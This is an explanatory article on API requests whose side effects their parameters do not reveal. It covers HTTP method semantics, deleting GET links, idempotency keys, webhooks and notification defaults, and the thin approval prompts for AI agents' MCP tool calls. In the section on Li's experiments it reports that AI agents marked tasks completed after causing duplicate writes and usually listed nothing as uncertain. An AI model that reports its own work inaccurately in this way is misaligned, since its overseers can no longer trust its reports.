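# Hidden side effects of API requests that their parameters do not reveal

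## What an API request shows and what it leaves out

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that one program offers to others. A shop's website uses a payment company's API to take card payments, and a phone app uses a calendar's API to add a meeting. The caller asks for an operation by sending an API request to the server, the program that offers it, and the server sends back a response. Many of these messages travel over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages.

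Often nobody reviews an API request before it is sent. When a person or another program does, they have to decide from a few lines of text whether to let it through. The text shows what the caller asked for, but the server can do much more. It may also email a customer, charge a card, or delete records that depend on the one in the request.

### The parts of a request

Take an invented company that rents out meeting rooms and lets its customers' programs book them. A program that wants room 204 at ten on Tuesday sends this:

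```
POST /v1/bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: rooms.example
Authorization: Bearer tok_7f3a
Content-Type: application/json

{"room": "204", "day": "tuesday", "hour": 10}
```

The first word is the method, one of a short list of verbs that HTTP defines. GET requests information. HTTP defines it as safe, meaning essentially read-only, but according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, only the application's code can make it so. POST sends the server data to process. HTTP does not guarantee that a POST request is safe or idempotent (having the same intended effect whether sent once or several times).

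The path, `/v1/bookings`, follows the method. The path and the host name on the next line make up the endpoint, which is the address of the operation. The arguments, in curly brackets at the bottom, specify the room, day and hour. The `Content-Type` line only gives the format of those arguments.

The remaining line, `Authorization`, carries the credential. Here it is a token, a string the server looks up to find out who is calling and what that caller may do. Anyone who holds the token can use it.

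If the request succeeds, the server returns the status code `201 Created` and a line or two of data, such as a booking number. A reviewer who has to decide before the request is sent doesn't have this response.

### Same request, different outcome

It is tempting to read the request as a full description of what will happen. But the server combines it with several things that are not in it:

*new state and outside effects = f(request, credential, stored data, configuration, server code, time)*

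"Request" here means the method, endpoint and arguments. The credential is separate because reviewers usually see the other three but not it. "New state" means the server's own data after the request, and "outside effects" means changes in other systems.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines HTTP as a stateless protocol, which means that a server can interpret each message without using earlier ones. The server can still store data between requests. The rooms company has a database, for example, and every booking changes it. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, describes the effect of an operation as a probability, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *u*). This is the chance that the server ends in state *s′* after operation *u*, given that it was in state *s* before. The caller may have no way to see *s*.

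In the simple version of the booking example, the token belongs to Ana, room 204 is free, and nobody has changed the account's settings. The server adds one row to its bookings table and returns a booking number.

An account setting can change what a request does without changing the request itself. Last spring an administrator at Ana's firm ticked a box labelled "invite the team to every booking". Ana's program still sends exactly the same bytes, but the server now emails nineteen colleagues as well as adding the row. The response looks the same as before because the service's developers never included invitations in it.

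A developer could change the setting back and replace the token with one from the practice workspace that the firm provides for testing, leaving every other line of the request the same. The server would then write the booking into a practice copy of the database and answer `201 Created`. This would not reserve the real room 204, so someone else could be using it on Tuesday.

The other hidden inputs work the same way:

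- **Stored data:** if the database lists room 204 as one half of a hall with a folding wall, the booking blocks room 205 too.
- **Server code:** if the company installed a new version overnight that turns on the heating in every booked room, the heating comes on.
- **Time:** the argument `tuesday` means tomorrow if the request arrives on Monday, and six days ahead if it arrives on Wednesday.

So waiting for the response would only partly help, even if the caller could undo the booking afterwards. The response can also go missing. In Wang's central example, a server carries out an operation but loses the connection before its reply arrives. The caller gets a timeout, just as it would if the operation had never happened. Resending the request is right if the operation never happened, but creates a duplicate if it did. Wang argues that a more capable model cannot fix this, because it receives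 the same information in both cases.

Some experimental evidence supports blaming the interface for duplicate effects. Wang kept the task, server, injected fault and model fixed, and varied only what the interface exposed or enforced. Interfaces with explicit rules about effects reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points, pooled across three model families. Because the failures were staged in a purpose-built benchmark, the result is weak evidence of how often duplicates happen in ordinary use.

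### Side effects, and four reasons they stay hidden

A side effect is any change that a request causes outside the response it returns, whether or not the caller wanted it. Unlike a side effect in medicine, it can be the intended result, such as the booking that Ana asked for.

A hidden effect is a side effect that a reader cannot infer from the request's method, endpoint and arguments alone. The nineteen emails are hidden in this sense, but the new row in the bookings table is not, since anyone would expect it from a POST to `/v1/bookings`. The emails count as hidden even if the reviewer is the administrator who ticked the box, because that knowledge didn't come from the request.

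Sometimes the effect comes from a default that the caller did not set. Suppose the booking operation accepts a fourth argument, `remind`, which defaults to true. If the caller leaves it out, the server will text Ana an hour before the meeting. A reviewer who sees only the three arguments in the request has no reason to suspect a fourth. This is probably the mildest case, since documentation often lists defaults and the caller can override them.

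A request's effect can also depend on data stored on the server. *Tools* (2026) gives an example in the specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which AI applications discover and call external tools. A program adds a product to a shopping basket by sending a product code and an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`. The server keeps the basket's contents under that identifier and looks them up at each call. The identifier doesn't show a reviewer what is already in the basket, and neither does the documentation, which describes baskets only in general. Someone has to query the server to find out, and the contents can change before the request is sent.

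A request can also have effects in another system. Suppose the rooms company passes each booking to the firm that runs the building, and that firm's software turns on the heating and schedules a receptionist. The receptionist's shift would not appear in the rooms company's documentation or database, even if the documentation were complete and the database open for inspection, so anyone who wanted to know about it would have to ask the building firm.

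Some effects are undocumented. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, sent test values full of quotes, backslashes and other special characters to servers that offer tools to AI applications. On Windows, a server for working with files received a name of the form `a:b` and wrote the data into an "alternate data stream" of the file `a`, a second body of data that ordinary file listings don't show. The server reported success, and the tool's description did not cover this behavior. Someone who knows what Windows does with a colon in a file name could predict the effect from the arguments, but very few reviewers will know this.

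These reasons overlap. The nineteen emails depend on a stored setting and also go to other people's mail systems, so a reviewer who found the setting would still need to know who is on the team.

### How an AI agent comes to propose a request

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps (find the document, create the ticket, send the email) and the user carries them out by hand. An AI agent is a model inside a program that can carry out the steps. The developer gives the model a list of tools. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, and the surrounding program turns that into a real request. A reviewer can intervene after the model writes this text and before the program sends the request.

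Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 so that developers would not have to write this connection separately for every pair of application and service. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) explains its three roles. The host is the AI application the user runs. An MCP server is a program that wraps an outside service and offers its functions as tools. The client is the component inside the host that communicates with a server.

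The client first requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. This list can depend on the credential, so two users of the same server may see different tools. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client sends the call, the server carries it out, and the client passes the result back to the model.

The reviewer of an MCP call has less information than the reviewer of the room booking. The July 2026 release post from the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) includes a sample request that calls a tool named `search` with the query `otters`. It is a POST request to `/mcp`. A call to a tool that wiped a customer's files could use the same method and path, so the reviewer has only the tool's name and arguments to judge by. The MCP server will often have to send its own API request to the service it wraps, possibly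 with a different credential, and the user sees none of that.

That release also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent. The maintainers note that applications built on the protocol can still keep state between calls, as the shopping basket does.

### What the approval prompt displays

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, that applications show confirmation prompts, and that they show the user the tool's inputs before the call. The specification says showing the inputs helps prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. This lets users check what a request contains, but it doesn't help them find out what the request will cause.

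Actual prompts are short. Majeed and colleagues describe ChatMCP, an application that opens a dialog before each tool call so that the user must allow or cancel it. Another application, 5ire, lets the user permit a tool always, never or only once. For the room booking, a typical prompt in an application like these would read roughly "book_room: room 204, tuesday, 10", with two or three buttons. It would read the same with the team invitations switched on, with the practice token, or with the folding wall.

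Servers can show the user more if their developers choose to. Under the July 2026 revision, a server can answer a call with a question, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol release post, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says this can be used to confirm the cost of a new project before the tool creates it, or to confirm a query that would delete data. The tool's name and arguments don't show that cost.

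Many MCP applications run tools without asking the user first. Majeed and colleagues collected 1,723 of these applications from GitHub and classified their code with a language model, which they checked against hand-labelled samples. Only 37.2% require the user to approve a tool call before it runs. In the rest, the model can run any tool that is switched on. Most of the 1,723 applications (77.2%) let users switch tools or servers on and off in advance, but 20.0% have neither that control nor an approval step. The sample is public code and counts each project once, however many users it has, so the share of real calls that need approval could be quite different.

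Approving a call also does not guarantee that the same call runs. In recorded Windows sessions, Yang and colleagues found that the command-line tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text before those calls reached the receiving program.

Hidden side effects would matter less if agents still mostly looked things up, as they did in the early months of MCP. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorts them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that directly change something external, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

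Stein had no record of calls, so Stein estimated usage from download counts for the 3,854 servers that had them, treating each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The figure therefore reflects what developers install and try out more closely than what agents do. Without weighting by downloads, action tools make up only 36% of published tools.

The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. A mouse-click tool may take only a screen position as its argument, and its effect depends on which button is there. Stein expects that reviewing calls to such tools will become laborious for users as the tools spread.

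## What HTTP methods promise and where the promise fails

The method is the one part of a request that ought to mean the same thing on every server. A reviewer who knows nothing about the rooms company can recognise a GET. If methods were reliable, the reviewer could approve every GET, check other requests more closely, and rarely open the documentation.

HTTP's designers had this kind of use in mind. The definitions are in HTTP Semantics (RFC 9110), the standard by Fielding and colleagues, and the Varnish web cache's website hosts a copy as *rfc9110*. The standard separates safe methods from the rest so that search-engine crawlers and programs that load pages in advance can follow links without risking harm. It also recommends that browsers and similar programs distinguish safe from unsafe methods when offering actions, so that users know an action is unsafe before they request it, which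 is close to the purpose of an approval prompt.

### Safe and idempotent, method by method

A client using a safe method neither requests nor expects any change on the server, and reasonable use shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden. Idempotence concerns only the effect of repeating a request, so a method can be idempotent without being safe.

| Method | What the client asks the server to do | Safe | Idempotent |
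|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Send the resource at this address | yes | yes |
| HEAD | Send only the headers that a GET would return | yes | yes |
| OPTIONS | List what this address supports | yes | yes |
| TRACE | Echo the request back | yes | yes |
| PUT | Replace the resource with the enclosed version | no | yes |
| DELETE | Remove the resource from this address | no | yes |
| POST | Process the enclosed data in the resource's own way | no guarantee | no guarantee |
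| PATCH | Change only the named parts of the resource | no | no guarantee |

PATCH is defined in a separate standard, and MDN's *Idempotent* groups it with POST as a method that isn't guaranteed to be idempotent. A PATCH that sets an email address is idempotent in practice, but one that adds 1 to a counter changes the value again with each repeat.

An idempotent operation can still do harm. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), a paper on training small models to use tools carefully, gives cancelling an order as an example of an idempotent operation. A second cancellation changes nothing, but the first may have done serious harm. Sending an email is not idempotent, because each repeat delivers another copy.

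Both definitions cover only what the client asked for. RFC 9110 gives two examples of safe requests with side effects. Most servers write a line to a log file for every request, and the log could fill the disk and crash the server. A click on a web advertisement is typically a GET, and it often charges the advertiser. Both requests still count as safe because the client did not request the extra behavior and is not accountable for it. Similarly, PUT still counts as idempotent even though a server may log every repeat or store a new revision each time.

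The standard establishes who is to blame, but the advertiser loses the money either way. On the mailing list of the group that maintains HTTP, Rose (2017) read the definition as a judgment that the client makes alone, presumably because the client cannot know what the server is doing. A reviewer on the client's side cannot know this either.

Nothing in the protocol forces a server to comply. Software that violates a "MUST" in the standard is non-compliant, but it will still run. GET and DELETE are words in the first line of a request. The server's software passes the request to whatever function a developer registered for that method and path, and that function can do anything the developer programs it to do. Browsers, caches and proxies handle only the request and the response, so they can't detect or block a GET function that writes to the database.

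### GET links that delete

On 4 May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a Windows program that made browsing feel faster by loading linked pages before the user clicked on them. Two days later, *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on Signal v. Noise, the blog of the software company 37signals, warned web developers that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page, including links such as "delete this" and "cancel that". Freitag's *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator* quotes the company as saying it found out after a few people reported that their pages in Backpack, its online organiser, were disappearing.

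The failure took four steps:

1. A developer made deletion an ordinary link, say to `/pages/12/delete`. Clicking a link sends a GET.
2. Knowing that this was risky, the developer added a script to the page that asked "Are you sure?" after a click.
3. A logged-in user opened the page. The accelerator collected the addresses of the links and requested each one.
4. There had been no click, so the script never ran. The server received the same GET that a confirmed click would have sent, and deleted the page.

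The confirmation existed only in the web page, and nothing in the request recorded it. An approval prompt in an AI application can fail in the same way, because a program that reaches the server by another route bypasses the prompt.

People disagreed about whose fault this was. In *Google Web Accelerator*, a message to a WordPress developers' list that October, Deaton (2005) quotes Google's position that the accelerator loaded only links that should have no side effects, because HTTP defines GET as safe. Willison (2005) had already objected to that argument in May, in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*. The standard of the time stated only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, and in internet standards that phrase allows valid exceptions.

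According to the same Google text, the accelerator skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark. Addresses with a question mark carry arguments, and Google seems not to have trusted developers to keep requests to such addresses free of side effects. This exception would not have protected `/pages/12/delete`, which has no question mark.

The current standard is stricter. If a parameter in the address selects an unsafe action, as in `page?do=delete`, the site owner MUST disable that action for safe methods. The 2005 evidence consists of early complaints about a few applications, so it shows that the failure occurred but not how many sites had such links, then or now.

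An attacker can also cause this kind of GET on purpose. Suppose the rooms company's website cancels a booking whenever someone visits `rooms.example/cancel?id=8841`. Ana has logged in, so her browser sends the site a cookie, a short text that identifies her, with each request. The attacker puts a link to that address on an unrelated page and labels it "holiday photos". Ana clicks, her browser sends the GET with her cookie, and the server cancels the booking. Every field of the request is genuine, but Ana did not intend to cancel anything. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery.

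Browsers have partial defences. By default, Chrome withholds cookies from most requests that start on another site, but it sends them when the user follows a link with a safe method, so following a link can still delete data if the site deletes on GET. Some servers check the `Referer` header, which names the page the request came from, although RFC 9110 cautions that not all requests contain it.

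### POST for every operation

A misused GET makes a dangerous request look safe. Harmless requests can also look dangerous, because many of them use POST. The standard defines POST as asking a resource to process the enclosed data according to that resource's own rules. Its examples range from submitting a form to posting on a message board, so a reviewer learns very little from seeing that a request uses POST.

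Some styles of API use POST for nearly everything. In a remote procedure call (RPC) API, the client sends all its requests to one address and puts the name of the function it wants in the body. MCP works this way, which is why the otter search in the previous section was a POST to `/mcp`. GraphQL, a query language that Facebook developed, usually has one address as well. These two requests would go to the same endpoint with the same method:

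```
POST /graphql
{"query": "query { booking(id: 8841) { room hour } }"}

POST /graphql
{"query": "mutation { cancelBooking(id: 8841) { status } }"}
```

Two GraphQL requests can have the same method and path even though one reads a booking and the other cancels it. The request body labels the difference, with `query` for a read and `mutation` for a write. A person who reads the body can use that label, but a firewall rule that checks only the method and path cannot. Like GET's promise to only read, the label is not enforced, so a developer can write a `query` function that changes the database.

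If an API doesn't use GET for reads, a rule that approves GET and stops everything else will stop every read. Caches and other programs between client and server can't identify the reads by method either. According to a blog post on bubbles.town, they treat every call to a JSON-RPC service (a common RPC format) as a change of state, which rules out caching and complicates retries.

Holtman (1998), in *The Safe Response Header Field*, pointed out that browsers could not tell whether a POST was safe, so they had to ask users a confusing question about reposting form data. He proposed that servers add `Safe: yes` to their responses. This experimental header could only help with repeated requests, because the server had already processed the first request by the time the header arrived.

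Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, define a new HTTP method, QUERY, which carries its arguments in the body like a POST but is safe and idempotent by definition. They note that when a client sends a search by POST, nobody can readily tell that it is a harmless query without specific knowledge of the server. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the method in June 2026 as RFC 10008, a Proposed Standard, which is the entry level of the standards track.

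Few reviewers will see a QUERY request soon. InfoQ (2026) reported in September that a widely used Rust library had merged support and that developers were tracking it for .NET and several other tools, but it expected widespread adoption to take years. Servers don't have to support QUERY, and one that doesn't recognize it should return an error. Where a service adopts it, a reviewer could tell a long search from a write by the request's method, but would still rely on the developer to have labelled the operation honestly, as with GET.

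### What PUT erases and DELETE keeps

Suppose the rooms company stores Ana's booking like this:

```
{"room": "204", "day": "tuesday", "hour": 10,
 "guests": ["Ben", "Chloe"], "notes": "step-free access"}
```

Her program then sends:

```
PUT /v1/bookings/8841
{"room": "204", "day": "tuesday", "hour": 11}
```

PUT replaces the whole stored resource with the version in the request. If a client uses PUT to move a meeting by an hour and leaves out the guests and the note about access, a server that follows the standard deletes both. The request mentions neither, so it looks like it only changes the time. To notice the loss, a reviewer would have to fetch the stored booking and compare it with the request.

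PATCH avoids this because it changes only the parts that the client specifies. In an example from the C++ Alliance's HTTP tutorial, a client sends a new email address for a user, and the user's name stays the same. Some APIs also leave omitted fields unchanged on PUT, contrary to the standard. Ana's request would do what it appears to do in those APIs, but the reviewer can't tell from the request which kind of server will receive it.

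Even a complete PUT can erase someone else's change. Suppose Ana's program reads the booking at 9:00 and Chloe adds a guest at 9:01. When the program sends back its 9:00 copy with the booking's new hour, it removes Chloe's guest. To prevent this, the server can attach a version tag to the booking when the program reads it, and the program can return that tag in the `If-Match` header of its PUT. If the booking has changed since, the server refuses the write. A reviewer who sees `If-Match` in a request knows that the request can't overwrite changes made after the program read the booking, provided the server enforces the header.

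A PUT request can affect resources other than the one it targets. In the standard's example, replacing the "current version" of an article might also create a separate entry in its version history and add links between versions. Fielding and colleagues write that the intent of PUT is visible to others "even though the exact effect is only known by the origin server".

A client uses DELETE to ask the server to remove the connection between an address and what the address provides. The standard doesn't require the server to destroy the underlying data or free the storage. The rooms company could comply by marking booking 8841 as cancelled and answering later requests for it with "not found", while keeping the guest list for ten years. The server may also reply `202 Accepted`, which means that the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet.

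This can mislead a reviewer into refusing a DELETE for fear of losing records, when an administrator may be able to reverse it in a minute. A reviewer may also approve a DELETE because a customer has asked the company to erase their personal data, even though it may only hide the data.

A badly chosen address can also break idempotence. If the company offers `DELETE /v1/bookings/next`, each repeat removes a different booking. A program that resends the request after a lost connection, on the assumption that repeating a DELETE has no further effect, can cancel a meeting by mistake.

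### When no answer comes back

HTTP distinguishes idempotent methods so that a client can automatically repeat a request, such as a PUT, if the connection breaks before the response arrives. For non-idempotent methods, RFC 9110 advises clients against automatic retries unless they have some way to know that a repeat is harmless or that the server never applied the original. Proxies must never automatically retry such requests. The standard also notes that some clients guess whether a retry is safe.

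For a reviewer this means that one approval can lead to several requests. Wang's example of a lost reply, described earlier, shows why the client cannot simply work out the right move from the timeout. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, keep two records apart, one of what happened in the world and one of what the caller observed. Their example is a program that pays an invoice and gets no acknowledgment. The payment either went through or it didn't, but the program's record reads "unknown", and whatever it does next is a bet:

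- It can pay again. If the first payment went through, the invoice has now cost double.
- It can assume success and carry on. If the first payment failed, the invoice stays unpaid while the order proceeds.
- It can request a refund to be on the safe side. If there was no payment, the refund is a second error.

In a classical transaction system, uncertainty about an operation's outcome is temporary because the participants run a recovery procedure that resolves it. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an outside service runs no such procedure with its callers, so the outcome stays unknown until the service offers a way to resolve it. Either a status page for each operation or a way to repeat the request harmlessly would be enough.

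An idempotency key is a way to repeat it harmlessly. Before sending the request, the client makes up a unique string for the operation and includes it:

```
POST /v1/bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: rooms.example
Authorization: Bearer tok_7f3a
Idempotency-Key: 9b1c-4e70
Content-Type: application/json

{"room": "204", "day": "tuesday", "hour": 10}
```

The server looks for the string in its records. If the string is new, the server makes the booking and stores the string with the result. If the client gets no response and sends the request again with the same string, the server returns the stored result without making another booking. The payment company Stripe uses strings like this for charges, and rejects a request that reuses one with different arguments.

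The key identifies one intended operation, so a customer who wants two identical charges needs two keys. A server that doesn't support keys will normally ignore the header and make the second booking, so a reviewer who sees a key in a request still needs to know whether the service supports them.

### How often AI agents duplicate a write

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what AI agents do when a write goes wrong. Li built six simulated services, for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents received ordinary office tasks, such as billing three customers and notifying the finance department, and the simulator made one write misbehave at a chosen moment. A hidden ledger recorded every effect that occurred, so a duplicate charge counted even if the agent later refunded it. Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models, including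 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The results depend heavily on the kind of fault. When the server carried out the write and only the acknowledgment got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs. They checked first, found the charge or post already there, and stopped. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of runs.

Checking whether a write took effect doesn't prevent duplicates if the first request is still on its way. In runs that tested this, the agent got a timeout, looked for the effect and found nothing. If it then sent the write again, the original could still arrive, 90 simulated seconds after it was sent. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

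Li proves that better reasoning cannot fully solve this. Suppose a write without a key times out at time *t*₀, and the request either never runs or runs late, at *t*₀ + *δ*. If changes take a time *λ* to become visible to the agent, it cannot tell the two cases apart until *t*₀ + *δ* + *λ*. An agent that always completes the task within a time *T* when the original request never runs must resend by *t*₀ + *T*. Whenever *δ* is larger than *T* + *λ*, the agent has seen the same things in the late case, so it resends there too and the write happens twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows an upper limit on *δ* or sometimes leaves the task unfinished.

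In another condition, the network delivered one request twice, and the same models ended up with duplicates in 74% of runs. Kovalenko and Redchych cite both results as showing that frontier agents repeat a write in 56–74% of episodes. That description fits the 56% reasonably well but not the 74%, because in those runs the agent could send the request once, receive an ordinary success message, and have no reason to suspect a duplicate. Only a key on the original request would have prevented it.

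In the basic setup, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accepted a key. Li then ran four of the models with keys available on every such write and nothing else changed. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. By type of fault, the rates were:

| What went wrong | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| The write happened, but the request timed out | 9% | 4% |
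| The write happened, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch was written before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The request was still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or created a new one for the retry. None of the 432 late-arriving writes that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate.

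This is good evidence that keys work when a service implements them properly, and it agrees with Wang's finding that explicit rules in the interface reduce duplicates. It is much weaker evidence of how often duplicates happen in real use, because the services were simulated, every one of these runs contained a fault by design, and Li chose the 90-second delay. Li also added the comparison with keys after registering the study's plan, so it is exploratory. Every task ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once, which may have lowered the duplicate rates. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates from late-arriving requests rose from 58% to 71%.

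Waiting before a retry was a poor substitute for keys unless the delay was short and known. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Agents duplicated 13% of the writes they had no way to check, compared with 28% to 31% of those they could look up. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the human operator. Unlike most real operators, Li's simulated operator could see what had happened and always answered truthfully.

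Many client libraries resend failed requests automatically, without the agent's involvement. Li simulated this with a layer that retried up to three times without telling the model, and the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once dropped from 72% to 50%. A reviewer who approves a charge through such a library sees one request, but the server may receive four. Li recommends adding a standard key argument to MCP, where a server can currently only hint that a tool is idempotent.

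The agents' reports usually didn't reveal the damage either. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent marked the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

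## Requests that start other programs and notify other people

An idempotency key stops the rooms company from making the same booking twice, but it does not affect the programs that react to the booking. A heating controller, a shared calendar and a billing script may all respond to one successful POST, and each may then send more requests. Some of the people who get messages as a result may never have heard of the company.

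### How one write reaches other programs

Suppose Ana's request for room 204 succeeds. In a typical service, the next steps are roughly these:

1. The server adds the booking to its database.
2. It publishes an event, a short record such as `booking.created` with the booking's number and time.
3. It looks up which programs have subscribed to that kind of event, and sends the event to each of them.
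4. Each subscriber does its own work. If that work changes another record, in this system or another company's, the process starts again from there.

Many services handle everything after the first step in the background, so Ana's program may receive `201 Created` before any subscriber has started.

A webhook is the usual way to subscribe a program that runs somewhere else. Someone at Ana's firm registers it once, with a request like this:

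```
POST /v1/webhooks
{"event": "booking.created",
 "url": "https://building.example/new-booking"}
```

From then on, the rooms company sends a POST to that address for every new booking. The receiving program should answer quickly with a success code. If the sender doesn't get one in time, it usually sends the event again, at longer and longer intervals. If the building firm's program received the event but its answer got lost, it could schedule a receptionist twice. Ana's key can't prevent this, because it covers only her request to the rooms company.

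Google and Microsoft also let programs subscribe to changes in calendar events. Google's *Reminders & notifications* distinguishes the emails that notify people of a changed event from "push notifications", which notify another server.

A database trigger works at a lower level. It is code that lives inside the database, which runs it whenever a row in a certain table changes:

```
CREATE TRIGGER after_booking
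AFTER INSERT ON bookings
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION update_room_totals();
```

A database trigger that runs when a row is added normally does so whether the row came from the API, a nightly import or an administrator's command. A developer who has read all of the server's own code could still miss the trigger.

Business software lets people who don't program set up similar reactions. Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking tasks and bugs as "issues", stores notification schemes that list who gets a message about each kind of event. In an example from Atlassian, an entry points to a group field on the issue instead of naming recipients, so the message goes to whichever group someone has entered there.

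Software teams use build pipelines to test and release code automatically. GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, calls its version Actions. An Actions workflow is a file in the project's repository (its store of code) that lists the events that start it and the commands to run, which might test the code or install it on live servers. In one example from GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, opening an issue with two labels starts three runs, one for the opening and one for each label.

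All these lists of subscribers are stored in settings, a database or a file, and are not included in the request. Developers build services this way so that, for example, the building firm can subscribe to bookings without anyone changing Ana's program, and the rooms company can replace its billing script without telling its callers. But a reviewer has to look up the subscribers, and may not have permission to do so. According to Atlassian's *Issues*, even retrieving Jira's list of event types requires administrator rights.

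Reading the list isn't always enough either, because a reviewer who reads a workflow file carefully could still be wrong about whether the workflow will run. A GitHub workflow can have a filter that makes it run only when a push (an upload of code changes) touches certain files. If the push contains more than 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes), GitHub ignores the filter and runs the workflow. It does the same if working out which files changed takes too long. If more than 3,000 files changed and the matching ones aren't among the first 3,000, the workflow doesn't run.

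### The same request with two tokens

GitHub's documentation also contains an unusually clear example of a credential changing what a request does. It shows this command in two workflows:

```
gh issue edit $ISSUE_URL --add-label "triage"
```

The workflows differ only in the token. The first uses a personal access token, which belongs to a user. When the command adds the label, GitHub starts every workflow triggered by new labels. The second uses `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which GitHub provides for use inside workflows. The issue gets the same label, but no other workflow starts.

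GitHub has this rule to prevent loops. Without it, a workflow that runs on every push and itself pushes code would keep starting itself.

The rule has two exceptions. The `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events, which exist to start workflows on demand, always start them. If a workflow uses `GITHUB_TOKEN` to open or update a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), GitHub prepares the resulting runs but holds them until a user with write access approves them. Labelling or closing the pull request with that token starts no runs. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists only the first exception in its edition for Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. The same call with the same kind of token can therefore have different results on two installations of GitHub.

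The approval prompt "add label triage to issue 12" would be the same for both tokens. An AI agent on a developer's own computer may well use that developer's personal token, in which case a label it adds can start workflows that test, publish or deploy code. GitHub recommends a personal token or a GitHub App's token to people who want one workflow to start another. A developer who switches tokens to make one step work should check what else the workflow writes, since those writes can now start other workflows too.

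### Chains that nobody planned

Automation rules form a graph, with an arrow from rule A to rule B if A's action produces an event that starts B. A request can cause the effects of the rules it starts directly and of every rule reached from them by following the arrows.

With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows between different rules, or 90 for ten rules and 2,450 for fifty. Most won't exist, but whoever adds an eleventh rule has 20 new arrows to check and may not know about the other ten rules. If some rules belong to another company, there may be nobody who can see the whole map.

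Rules that trigger each other form a loop. Suppose one rule at Ana's firm copies every changed booking into a shared calendar, and another copies every changed calendar entry back into the bookings. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they can run until someone notices, unless one of them first checks whether anything has actually changed. GitHub advises its users to avoid "recursive or unintended workflow runs" because they add to the bill.

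Some chains are deliberate and well documented. Microsoft describes how an administrator can give a meeting room its own mailbox, so that users can invite the room to a meeting as if it were a person. The server checks the room's schedule and accepts or rejects the invitation on its behalf. If it accepts, it creates a second event in the room's calendar, and it updates that event if the organiser later moves the meeting. A reviewer would see only one more email address in the list of attendees, perhaps with the word `resource` next to it.

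Atlassian's *Allow to skip adding entries to the users notifications section* describes a Jira app whose developers used an issue field to pass messages. When users wrote to the field, Jira fired a webhook and the app reacted. The developers knew that each write would normally send emails, so they turned those off. Jira still added an entry to the users' notification lists and to the issue's history every time, and users complained about the number of entries.

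This complaint and GitHub's warning make it plausible that unplanned chains are a routine nuisance, but they are only two sources. Estimating how many rules interact would take a large collection of rules from real accounts.

### Who gets an email by default

When the chain ends with a person, the outcome often depends on an argument that the caller left out. Google's *Events* covers adding a calendar event and Google's *Method* covers sharing a file in Google Drive, which also gives the recipient access to it. Microsoft Graph is Microsoft's API for Outlook and its other office services. The defaults differ a lot:

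| Request | Argument that controls messages | If the caller leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar: create an event | `sendUpdates` | No notifications, though "some emails might still be sent" |
| Google Drive: share a file with a person or group | `sendNotificationEmail` | Google emails them |
| Microsoft Graph: create an event | none listed | The server invites every attendee |
| Jira: edit an issue | `notifyUsers` | Jira emails the people watching the issue |
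| Jira: create an issue | none listed | Jira follows the project's notification scheme |

Google Calendar sends no notifications by default, but Google Drive does, so a reviewer cannot infer one API's default from the other's. The Calendar documentation gives the default for `sendUpdates` as "false", although the only values the parameter accepts are `all`, `externalOnly` and `none`. Presumably "false" is left over from the older yes-or-no argument that `sendUpdates` replaced, and means the same as `none`.

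Google Drive handles one case better by making the side effect visible to anyone reviewing the request. When a caller transfers a file to a new owner, Drive demotes the current owner to a writer, and the caller has to include the argument `transferOwnership` "as an acknowledgement of the side effect". Google also doesn't let the caller switch off the email for such a transfer.

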